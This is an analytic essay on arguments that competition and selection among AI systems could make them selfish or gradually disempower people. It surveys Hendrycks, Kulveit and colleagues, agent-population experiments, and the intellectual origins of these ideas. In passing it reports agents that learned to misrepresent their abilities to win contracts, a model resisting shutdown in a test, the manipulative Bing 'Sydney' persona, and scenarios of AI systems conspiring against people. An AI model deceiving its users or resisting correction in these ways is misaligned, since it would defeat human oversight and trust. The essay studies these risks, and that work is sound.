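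*Group selection* favours groups whose members make sacrifices for each other. Hendrycks thinks groups made up entirely of AI systems would defeat mixed groups once people only slowed them down, just as a jury of adults would do better than one that included toddlers. Animals that are kind within their group can also be vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzees are. However, today's competing groups are companies and countries, which contain both people and AI systems, and an AI system that helps its own company can benefit the people in it. This is a good reply as long as people contribute something or the law requires their involvement, but a country with such a law might fall behind one without it.

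Hendrycks argues that intelligent systems would reason their way to treating people well only if three things are true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems choose to act on them. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 34 percent. Even an AI system that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible might replace people with digital minds that needed less space and energy.

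A better argument for optimism is that developers can train good habits into AI systems, so the systems don't have to discover morality themselves. Children likewise learn to keep promises long before they study ethics. Hendrycks himself suggests giving AI systems an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions, or a "moral parliament" in which simulated delegates for different moral theories bargain over what to do. He worries that selection would gradually remove such safeguards, because systems without them would have more options. Whether that happens depends again on what makes a system spread.

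### Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers have begun to study this by letting language-model agents compete. In an experiment from December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game where they could donate resources to each other. The better-performing half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, decreased among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents.

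In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) note that this design couldn't separate selection from a general drift in the newcomers' strategies, and they describe an experiment they designed to do so. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

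Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, they produced. Bankrupt agents were removed. To replace each one, a model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral comparison without payments, two random agents were removed each round, and the replacements' prompts came from random parents. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them about the payments or how well they had done.

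The researchers ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

At first, an agent with average results would have lost about 210 units a round in either market and gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Prompts that told agents to double-check their work spread in the first market. In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator". Models do better at hard arithmetic when they write out the steps, so prompts that saved tokens also ruined the answers. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

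These agents had arguably become selfish by Hendrycks's definition. Their prompts spread because they were cheap to run. A customer would have paid for mostly wrong answers, although no agent intended to cheat anyone. The same model became far more accurate in a market that fined mistakes. The experiment supports both Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce harmful behaviour without intent and Boudry and Friederich's claim that the result depends on the selection criteria.

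The evidence for the harmful effect is fairly strong within this small setting. Accuracy tended to rise even when agents disappeared at random, though this could have been chance, so the rewriting is unlikely to have caused the fall in accuracy in the token market. It may also explain part of the rise to 94 percent. But the experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and only the prompts evolved. A real customer might also notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, so Hendrycks's argument applies better to work that customers can't check.

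Other experiments examined whether agents cooperate with one another. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents that refused to cooperate started as a quarter of the population. When the rules set no explicit punishment, they took over by the second round. Higher penalties moved the whole population to cooperative strategies. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) compared Kimi-K2 agents that tried to cooperate, deceive or maximise their payoffs. The payoff-maximisers came to dominate one of the games.

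Results from 2026 were more encouraging. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four recent models from three companies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, using a process that copies successful agents more often. Cooperation had the advantage in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents could use arrangements such as contracts to support cooperation. As the population shifted towards better-performing agents, the share of cooperative outcomes rose to 90 to 100 percent.

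These results count against the idea that selection always favours ruthless agents. They are much weaker evidence that selection would favour agents that are kind to people, because the players were all AI agents. Hendrycks expects AI systems to find reasons to cooperate with one another, and fears that this cooperation will not include people.

### Why one model's behaviour isn't evidence of selection

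A single model may try to avoid being switched off during a test, which is worrying but doesn't show that natural selection caused the behaviour. The model might have learned it from stories about people and robots who wanted to survive, or its training might have rewarded persistence. It might also have inferred that it couldn't finish its task if it were switched off. Boudry and Friederich treat this last possibility, which AI researchers call *instrumental convergence*, as a separate argument for expecting dangerous AI, because it would apply even if only one AI system had ever existed.

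Evidence of selection has to come from a population. Suppose three of a developer's ten AI agents resist being switched off, and new versions inherit the tendency. If customers choose which agents to keep over several rounds, and eight in ten then resist, selection may be responsible. Researchers would still need to compare this result with a population in which agents were removed at random, because the process of making new versions could have caused the increase.

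*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated world where they gathered energy and could reproduce. They reproduced without instructions to do so, which the paper took as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives". But the agents started under identical conditions, and their underlying models had finished training before the simulation began. The tendency to reproduce must have come from that training or from the options in the simulation, since there had been no earlier generations for selection to act on.

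*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) attributes similar behaviour to what a model learned in training, which it compares to a genetic memory. Its agents stopped attacking each other when they competed for mates instead of survival. Existing agents can respond to new incentives without any selection, as the fish farmers did.

Deception can also develop within individual agents. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. However, the researchers didn't remove the less successful agents or copy the others. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to selection. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, it picks a program from an archive, has a language model alter it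 and tests the new version on benchmarks. If a harmful trait became steadily more common in such an archive, that would be much better evidence for Hendrycks's argument, although people would still have chosen the benchmarks.

Selection could spread a trait that began in one model. If training produces a self-preserving model that is harder to remove, and developers build its successors from it, self-preservation might become more common.

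### Restraining selection

Hendrycks thinks unchecked evolution would be bad for AI systems as well as for people. In nature, competition has produced claws, shells, toxins and antibodies, often using up resources and causing suffering without leaving species better off than their ancestors. AI systems might get trapped in similar arms races. They might also lose every value that didn't help them spread, as Bostrom feared would happen to uploads. Hendrycks answers people who welcome AI systems as humanity's "rightful heirs" by arguing that those heirs might have miserable lives.

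One of his remedies is an *AI Leviathan*, a group of AI systems that band together to stop any member or outsider from seizing power. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that early humans also banded together to restrain would-be tyrants. Weapons helped because they let a small person threaten a much stronger one. A Leviathan powerful enough to win every conflict would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but its members could have different goals.

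The group would work only while no member was stronger than all the others combined. Suppose the strongest has 40 percent of all computing power and the rest have 60 percent. If its power grows 5 percent a month faster than theirs, it overtakes them all in the ninth month. The weaker members might not be able to make up the difference with weapons if advanced AI systems have few weaknesses. The members could also fail together or conspire against people. Hendrycks acknowledges these risks, but the risk of conspiracy is especially serious for him because he has argued that the ties between AI systems will tend to exclude people.

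He suggests preventing a conspiracy by making AI systems depend on people. Reef-building corals shelter algae, which in return give the corals up to 90 percent of the organic material the algae make. Engineers might similarly build AI systems that work properly only if people are doing well. He admits that evolution might remove this dependency, since a system without it could be more efficient. Someone would have to keep checking that the dependency remained, so a Leviathan would need human oversight from the start.

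Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI and agree on international limits. He points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and says cooperation against nuclear proliferation stopped several countries from developing a bomb. These examples are encouraging evidence that rivals can agree, but AI may have no equivalent to the few critical steps, such as uranium enrichment, that nuclear inspectors can watch for.

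His most contentious advice is that people should avoid giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, and avoid building systems that can suffer or that deserve rights. He thinks people and AI systems might one day share society fairly, but rights granted too early would make it harder to remove harmful systems. People may also protect an AI system that says "ouch" or begs them not to switch it off, whether or not it feels anything. Selection could therefore favour systems that merely seem to suffer.

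That is a good argument against giving AI systems a right never to be switched off or a right to copy themselves freely, but a weaker one against protecting them from cruelty. Animal welfare laws restrict how farmers treat livestock but still let farmers decide which animals breed. A ban on causing AI systems needless suffering could likewise leave people in control of copying. If developers mistakenly made systems that could suffer, following all of Hendrycks's advice might leave those systems without protection for decades.

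An AI system with property rights would have something to lose by breaking the law, and people could pay it to cooperate. But it could also spend its earnings on more copies of itself, and its lineage might gradually and legally acquire most of the world's wealth.

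## How people could lose influence without selfish AI

People could lose control of their own societies even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen step by step, without a revolt or a plot. They published the argument again that summer at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

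AI researchers call a system *aligned* if it does what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting companies. These systems also need human work and consent to function, so they can't neglect people entirely. People can easily overlook how much that need protects them, because no society has ever been without it, but cheaper machine substitutes would remove that need.

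### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American economic output, and for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labour. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because she is paid to work. If AI did their work, she and the barista would both lose their wages and, as Alexander had warned, most of their influence as customers.

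Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. AI may eventually do both. A firm can run an AI system all night without paying it a minimum wage or making social security contributions, and its rivals then have to do the same or charge more. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that AI is likely to acquire soon, which would make people less competitive even before AI has those skills.

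In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over the last ones, so rising wages wouldn't prove that workers were safe.

The economics of trade suggests that people could still find work at some wage. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that he accepted this principle but thought employing people could be more trouble than their work was worth. Firms wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, he said, and the law forbids it anyway.

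As an invented example, suppose people hold half of all wealth and AI-run firms outside their control hold the rest. People's holdings grow by 3 percent a year and the firms' by 30 percent. After ten years people are 34 percent richer, but the firms have almost fourteen times their starting wealth, and people's share of all wealth has dropped to about 9 percent. After twenty years it is below 1 percent.

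Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a situation in which people live well, perhaps better than ever, but can no longer direct much of the world's resources towards anything they care about. Bostrom described two ways of losing a competition, and this is the milder one.

*Absolute disempowerment* means that people struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to it. With the same numbers, total wealth grows about 7.6 times in ten years. If the price of land rises equally fast, people can afford only about 18 percent as much land as they could at the start, even though they are richer. Food and housing might become unaffordable even as entertainment and medicine become almost free.

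### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, as beliefs, customs, values, art and media. Some ideas spread because they help the people who adopt them, such as a recipe or a way of settling disputes. Others exploit human weaknesses, as addictive videos do. But all of them have needed people to pass them on, and this has limited the damage. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a now-extinct medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex.

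AI systems could remove this limit by writing, recommending and reading most of what circulates. An ideology that ruined its human followers might then keep spreading without them. New ideas could also appear faster than people learned to resist them. Societies took decades to get used to spam and online radicalisation. A very persuasive AI companion may be harder to recognise as a problem, because it offers patience and affection that its user has trouble finding elsewhere.

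The paper's early example is "Sydney", the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in 2023 when it became emotional, manipulative or hostile. Users shared these conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company, so a personality can pass from one AI system to another through ordinary text. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so the example doesn't show that AI culture can spread without them.

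Human culture might also become marginal even as it flourishes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, but which have little influence over the states around them.

### States

A government can't ignore its citizens if it needs their taxes and military service. This dependence gives even the subjects of a dictatorship some protection, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. But if wages made up only 5 percent of output, a government could wait for a general strike to end.

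Political scientists use the term *rentier states* for countries whose governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect in any country. AI could also replace much of the police and army, and surveillance might let a government stop protests before they began. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, citizens might be unable to understand their own rights without asking another AI system.

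### How one loss speeds up another

These systems may keep each other in check, but harm in one can also spread to the others. States regulate companies, and public opinion influences states. Yet the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that earned huge profits by replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of more automation, while the people it had replaced would have less money to oppose it.

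Attempts to solve the problem in one system can also shift it to another. If a government pays a basic income to people who have lost their jobs, it protects them from poverty but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. If it controls what AI systems may say, to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what citizens believe. Giving voters more direct power over the government would make it easier for whoever shapes public opinion to control the government too. These risks are reasons to protect several systems at once, but they don't show that a basic income would leave people worse off than no income.

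### Selection and incentives

Kulveit and colleagues expect both incentives and selection to make firms replace people. If a rival's AI system approves loans in seconds, a bank that has a person approve every loan might drop that rule to keep its customers, or keep the rule and go bankrupt. They write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

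Selection among states is slower because states rarely disappear. A country that insisted on human commanders and officials might lose wars or influence to countries that didn't, but its leaders would probably notice and copy their rivals before that happened.

Culture changes mostly through selection. Songs and conspiracy theories can't respond to incentives, but some spread more than others. If AI systems choose most of what circulates, whatever is easy for them to process and pass on will have an advantage, whether or not it is good for people.

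Other parts of the argument require neither selection nor selfish AI systems. A government funded by AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, even if it has no rivals. A student who decides not to train as a translator and a lonely person who prefers an AI companion are both following incentives, and neither choice depends on competition driving anyone out.

Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, would end selection among states, but a world government that got its revenue and its police from machines would still have little need for people. It would have to protect them for some other reason, such as a constitution it couldn't change or leaders who cared about them.

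### Could people keep control as owners?

The wealth example assumes that people own none of the fast-growing firms. If people owned all of these firms, the profits would belong to them, however little work they did. If only half of what people owned at the start were shares growing by 30 percent a year, they would still hold about 35 percent of all wealth after ten years, instead of 9 percent.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that companies still work mostly for their shareholders' benefit, even though shareholders often have little idea what the companies are doing. The commenter expects AI to concentrate power in a few people, and can't see how everyone would lose it. If people were starving while the economy built gold statues to honour AI, the commenter argues, a politician could surely win an election by promising to stop the building.

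Duvenaud replies with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they missed out on most of the new wealth. But this was largely because their money was in land, and a family that had bought shares in railways and cotton mills could have done very well. The example shows the danger of owning the wrong assets, which a public fund could avoid by holding part of every AI company on behalf of every citizen. Without such a fund, Duvenaud's other example is more worrying. In 2025 an ordinary investor could not buy shares directly in Anthropic or xAI, because both were privately held.

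Keeping the shares might be harder than getting them. Property is only as safe as the courts and police that protect it, and Duvenaud compares future owners to a king who has become a figurehead. He doubts that AI systems could be denied legal rights forever if they were more productive and charismatic than people. In the LessWrong discussion, one of his co-authors also expects this denial of rights to be the first safeguard to weaken. If AI systems gained legal rights, they could earn and invest for themselves.

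Even ordinary taxes might dispossess people. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses that have become too large for them. In Duvenaud's example, a family living comfortably on an acre of land might one day seem "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" about how people would lose their property, and he thinks they might keep a small share of the economy's income forever. Ownership would probably protect people well as long as governments answered to them. Ownership can't replace political power, though, because a government that no longer needed its citizens could change the law on what they own.

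If a few people kept control, everyone who had lived on wages could still lose out. Drago and Laine (2025) focus on this danger in *The Intelligence Curse*, named after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do badly by their ordinary citizens. They argue that powerful people who can buy intelligence from machines get little return from educating or employing anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that competition could eventually take control away from the powerful as well. Drago and Laine's argument about ordinary people needs fewer assumptions.

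### Could people keep control as voters?

Duvenaud thinks the many people who expect democracy to prevent this have misunderstood its history. In his view, Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries mainly because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to make a country grow. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power had more productive economies and stronger armies, so competition between states favoured democracy. Kulveit and colleagues add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in public education under authoritarian governments and became democracies about two generations later.

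Once machines can do the work and the fighting, Duvenaud expects the same competition to favour governments that don't share power. Unemployed citizens would have plenty of spare time, and if they all lived on a basic income, the only way to get richer would be to campaign for a larger one. To the extent that the total was fixed, one group's gain would be another's loss. He thinks a government that allowed the resulting protests would become unstable and lose ground to governments that suppressed them.

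He also doesn't expect elections to stop the process. In the highlights published with 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, he predicts that every party will promise to protect jobs but none will have a workable way to do it, because any country that slowed automation would fall behind. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since none of the countries that built them held a referendum first.

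History only partly supports this account. North Korea needs its workers and treats them terribly, and slave-owners needed their slaves, so being needed is not enough to make people free, though it may help. Governments also treat some people fairly well even though the economy doesn't need them. Pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, but they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But workers who expect to grow old have their own reasons to support pensions, and they might not feel the same way about supporting a whole population without jobs.

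Norway is perhaps the most encouraging case. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Its government continued to depend on Norwegians' work and taxes, but the example still suggests that rules and habits established before a windfall can survive it.

### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

An AI adviser that really served its user would tell her which policies would reduce her influence. Duvenaud calls this "the biggest reason for hope". Another commenter on LessWrong doubts that the paper's scenario is plausible if developers can make AI systems do what their users intend at little extra cost, because people could then ask what was about to go wrong and what to do about it.

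Duvenaud replies that a warning doesn't solve a coordination problem, since people can see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it. In Alexander's example, each fish farmer would still make an extra $299 a month by disconnecting her filter, even if an adviser told her the lake was dying. But the advisers could also draft a contract and get all thousand farmers to sign it within minutes. Duvenaud accepts that AI should make cooperation easier, but says it isn't clear whether this will outweigh the stronger pressure to compete.

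He also doubts that governments would let everyone have such an adviser. Almost everyone agrees that AI systems shouldn't help people make bombs. A government could extend that restriction to helping people organise an effective protest, and keep unrestricted systems for itself.

Some people might not want the advice. One LessWrong commenter imagines a user who doesn't want anyone to question her cherished beliefs. If her adviser respected this wish, it might let her make a terrible mistake, but if it ignored the wish, it would be manipulating her, even if for her own good. Another commenter, borrowing an argument from Christiano, thinks the damage would be limited because those who did listen would keep their influence. If only 1 percent listened, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but wouldn't disappear.

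*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops questioning its advice. A safety check before release can't determine how much influence the system will have, because its later answers change how much the user trusts it.

### Could people get their influence back?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that people's loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over where civilisation is going and have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Evidence that people are losing influence is therefore not enough to show that they can never regain it.

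The argument for permanence is that even the worst governments of the past depended on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state run by machines could survive without meeting those needs, and its surveillance could prevent a revolution. These are good reasons to expect recovery to be much harder than in the past, but a split between rival powers or a change of mind among the people still in charge could give everyone else a chance to regain influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a long shortage of computer chips could give people time to rebuild their institutions while machines still needed their help.

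It would be unwise to rely on this, because delay can make recovery very difficult long before it becomes impossible. In the wealth example, people would keep their half if they took about 10 percent of the AI-run firms' wealth at the end of every year. If they waited ten years, they would have to take about 45 percent of it to get back to half, and they would have far less power to do so.

People who know the argument well disagree about how serious the threat is. Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if researchers solve alignment, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post calls it a problem but "not really an existential threat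 by itself". These are personal judgements, and the paper contains no model for choosing between them.

Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence followed by a coup or some other rapid seizure of power. Today, someone who declares himself president on the radio has to persuade many soldiers to support him. If the army were made up of robots, he would need to persuade only the people who controlled them.

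### Measuring and slowing the loss

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments and researchers start by tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much of the most popular media people still create themselves. Increasingly complicated legislation could be a sign that citizens are losing touch with the law. Duvenaud also describes plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track over time how much control people have.

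Employment figures alone could miss a loss of human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, looks for cases in which using AI leaves people with less control over their own beliefs, values or actions. It doesn't treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself, but it warns that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while everyone still has a job.

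Measurement would only show that people are losing influence. To slow that loss, Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation. Each policy would sacrifice some wealth or efficiency, so companies would have a reason to evade it, and a country that adopted it alone might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be temporary.

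They also want to give people more influence, for example through faster and more representative elections, or AI delegates that negotiate on a person's behalf and can keep up with other AI systems. For the longer term, they call for research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems aligned with human interests. They admit that nobody yet has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

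Duvenaud suspects that any stable solution would require strong global coordination. He compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. If the city has one government that cares about monkeys, it can protect the forest. Without such a government, someone living next to the last few trees will eventually want the land. People now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating. AI may make coordination much easier, but perhaps only after people have lost the influence to decide what to coordinate for. Duvenaud also fears a global agreement, because a bad one could be permanent.

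## Whether the later arguments descend from the earlier ones

Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country that limits AI to protect its people will fall behind countries that don't. Bostrom made much the same point in 2004 about a country that taxed outsourcing to protect good lives. The similarity doesn't prove that one argument grew out of the other, because two people can reach the same idea separately, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection.

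### What would count as evidence

Citations are the easiest evidence to check. A citation shows that the writer knew about the earlier work, but she may have added it to a related-work section after finishing her argument. It is stronger evidence when it supports a step in the argument. Acknowledgments can also link an early paper to a later one, as can a person who worked on both.

Without such a record, the texts themselves can provide evidence. Scholars of medieval manuscripts look for shared mistakes. If two copies of a poem contain the same strange misspelling, one scribe probably copied from the other, or both copied from the same source. A correct line that both copies share shows little, because every good copy would have it. Likewise, a step that two arguments share is good evidence of descent only if two people would be unlikely to think of it independently.

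The general idea that machines might evolve at people's expense fails this test. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the writer Samuel Butler sent a New Zealand newspaper a letter called "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that people were breeding better and better machines and would end up serving them, and he urged readers to destroy every machine. He reached this conclusion without using brain emulations or economic models.

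Bostrom's fear that competition could remove consciousness from a society that keeps getting richer is much more unusual. A later paper that relied on it would very probably descend from his work.

### What Hendrycks cites

Hendrycks lists 87 references. Two are by Bostrom, but neither is the 2004 paper, and none are by Hanson or Alexander. None of the eight people Hendrycks thanks for their help wrote the earlier warnings about emulations.

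One of the two Bostrom works is *Superintelligence*, which Hendrycks cites in an appendix contrasting his "evolutionary" view with older accounts of AI risk. In the older accounts, as he describes them, a single fanatical AI system destroys humanity, whereas in his own, evolutionary forces gradually erode it. His example of the older kind is the AI that turns the world into paper clips, which he argues would do badly among rivals that didn't share its obsession.

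The contrast is odd, because Bostrom had published his own evolutionary account nineteen years earlier and discussed part of it again in *Superintelligence*. Anyone who read the whole book would have read about the society without consciousness, so the missing reference doesn't prove that Hendrycks didn't know the idea. But he presents his view as a departure from Bostrom's rather than a development of it.

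The other work is *Astronomical Waste* (2003), about the losses from delaying the settlement of space. Hendrycks uses it against people who want to build advanced AI quickly so that intelligence can spread through the universe. He replies that even by their standards, slowing down would lose at most a few galaxies a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion galaxies are within reach and each year of delay loses five of them. A ten-year delay would then lose one twenty-millionth of the total, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by even one in a million. But he says he is adopting his opponents' reasoning only for the sake of argument, so this citation isn't evidence of descent either.

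*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* restates Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, so it can't serve as a separate test of where that argument came from.

### What Kulveit and colleagues cite

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge much more earlier work, starting with Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning dangers that could permanently ruin humanity's future. Bostrom warned there that evolution might slowly erode people's core values, without any single disaster that people would notice. His 2004 paper, which he had circulated in draft in May 2001, discusses the same worry at greater length. It refers readers to the 2002 paper for his distinction between a world that ends suddenly, with a "bang", and one that ends gradually, with a "whimper".

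The survey also mentions Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Hendrycks's paper, and the "Disneyland with no children" from *Superintelligence*. It leaves out Bostrom's 2004 paper and "Meditations on Moloch" but includes another essay by Alexander, *Ascended Economy* (2016), which describes groups of automated companies that could form a self-sufficient part of the economy with no need for people.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite Hanson's book within their argument, on the advantage of copying AI systems over training people. Hanson had illustrated this advantage in his 1994 essay with emulated lawyers. Bostrom had cited that essay on the economics of uploading and thanked Hanson for his comments. There is thus a documented path from Hanson's first essay to the 2025 paper, partly through Bostrom.

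Some of the same people were also involved in both the earlier and later work. Kulveit and colleagues thank Carl Shulman, who wrote about self-sacrificing emulations in 2010. Kulveit's co-author David Krueger wrote a long report in 2020 with the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch on how AI could endanger human existence, including through the side effects of many systems interacting.

The writing on emulation was only one of several sources. The claim that AI differs from earlier machines because it could replace workers in almost every mental task comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. In 2018 they warned that ordinary AI could bring back Malthusian conditions, in which people could not afford basic necessities and were too weak to protect their property. The argument about governments that no longer need taxpayers comes from political scientists who studied oil states.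 Someone who had read only these authors could have written most of what the paper says about the economy and the state.

Kulveit and colleagues inherited the argument about competition, but they mention the loss of consciousness, the most distinctive step in Bostrom's paper, only as something an earlier writer had discussed. Their own argument would work even if every AI system were conscious.

### Texts that moved the argument from uploads to AI

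More than ten years before Hendrycks's paper, Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) applied Bostrom's reasoning to AI. The essay begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protective coat or infect a cell, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 building blocks to 220.

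Sotala fears that technology could do something similar to people. Human nature has lasted because people can't easily change their desires, merge their minds or copy themselves. Each new technology removes one of these constraints, and whoever uses it may displace everyone who doesn't. He quotes both of Bostrom's upload scenarios at length. Between the other cases, he adds one about superintelligent AI, in which systems that don't respect human life and property might defeat those that do, then break up human settlements for raw materials.

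Sotala's essay is clear evidence of descent, because it quotes Bostrom and extends the argument to AI. It doesn't show that Hendrycks or Kulveit and colleagues got the idea from Sotala, whom none of them cite. Sotala is more pessimistic than Bostrom about the remedy, a singleton. He thinks it might work but expects every attempt to create one to fail and humanity to vanish, possibly within his lifetime.

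The RNA is a poor comparison for commercial AI. It could discard nearly everything because only copying was rewarded in the dish. A company's AI system has to do something that customers will pay for, so the company would lose customers if the system could only copy itself. The comparison works better for AI systems that have escaped human control.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes competition among tendencies that arise inside AI systems during training, rather than among emulations. Kulveit and colleagues quote its warning that machine learning, like economies and ecosystems, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their influence and might eventually dominate a system. Christiano also fears that machine learning will help people get whatever they can measure, which could be a slow catastrophe if what they can measure isn't what they want.

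In 2013 Christiano was much more optimistic about competition among future minds. The two views are compatible, because patient altruists can compete successfully only if someone has created them, and his later worry is about what training creates. But the difference between them shows that a shared author isn't always evidence of a shared argument. Assadi lists part of the 2019 essay, with the qualifier "arguably", alongside Shulman's paper on emulations as an account of how evolution could change what digital minds want.

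In Andrew Critch's "production web", the competitors are companies. He described it in a 2021 post on multipolar failure, and again with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in a 2023 survey of ways AI could harm whole societies. In the 2023 version, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies automate their internal work to act faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually they form a closed loop that needs no human workers or customers, and nothing in it rewards protecting human wellbeing.

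Suppose an automated mine sells metal to an automated factory, which builds robots for the mine. Each can agree to a contract in seconds and loses orders if it waits three days for a human manager's approval. Once both have stopped waiting, their trade can keep growing even if it poisons the local water, because nobody who drinks the water buys anything from either of them.

This closed loop is more distinctive than the idea of competition alone, and it resembles the self-sufficient companies in Alexander's *Ascended Economy*. Critch may have reached it independently, but Kulveit and colleagues clearly drew on earlier work, since they cite both versions and write that one of Critch and Russell's risks matches their own. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, in addition to other risks from AI.

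### The Darwinian ancestry

Hendrycks's main ideas have a different, better documented source. He takes his three conditions for natural selection from Lewontin and much of his account of selfishness from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued that evolution favours whatever gets genes copied, even at the organism's expense. Dawkins also coined the word *meme* for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind. Hendrycks cites others who applied the same logic to creative thought, economies and universes. Scholars often call this approach *generalised Darwinism*.

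One of Hendrycks's examples is alchemy. Alchemists taught their ideas to others, who kept the more useful ones and dropped the rest, until the ideas evolved into modern chemistry. A more alarming example is Nazism, which he treats as a meme that drove its believers to spread it by propaganda and war. Millions of Germans died as a result, even though the ideology promised to benefit them. Hendrycks's later argument needs the point this example illustrates, that people can work hard to spread something that destroys them. The example also shows that he could have reached that point without reading about uploads.

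If Hendrycks had drawn his main argument from the emulation literature, it would contain recognisable ideas from that literature. Hanson and Bostrom both wrote about wages falling to the cost of computing, and Bostrom feared that minds would break up into modules that feel nothing. Neither idea plays a part in Hendrycks's main argument. He and Bostrom mostly share ideas that both could have learned from Darwin, so it seems more likely that their papers have a common source than that his descends from Bostrom's.

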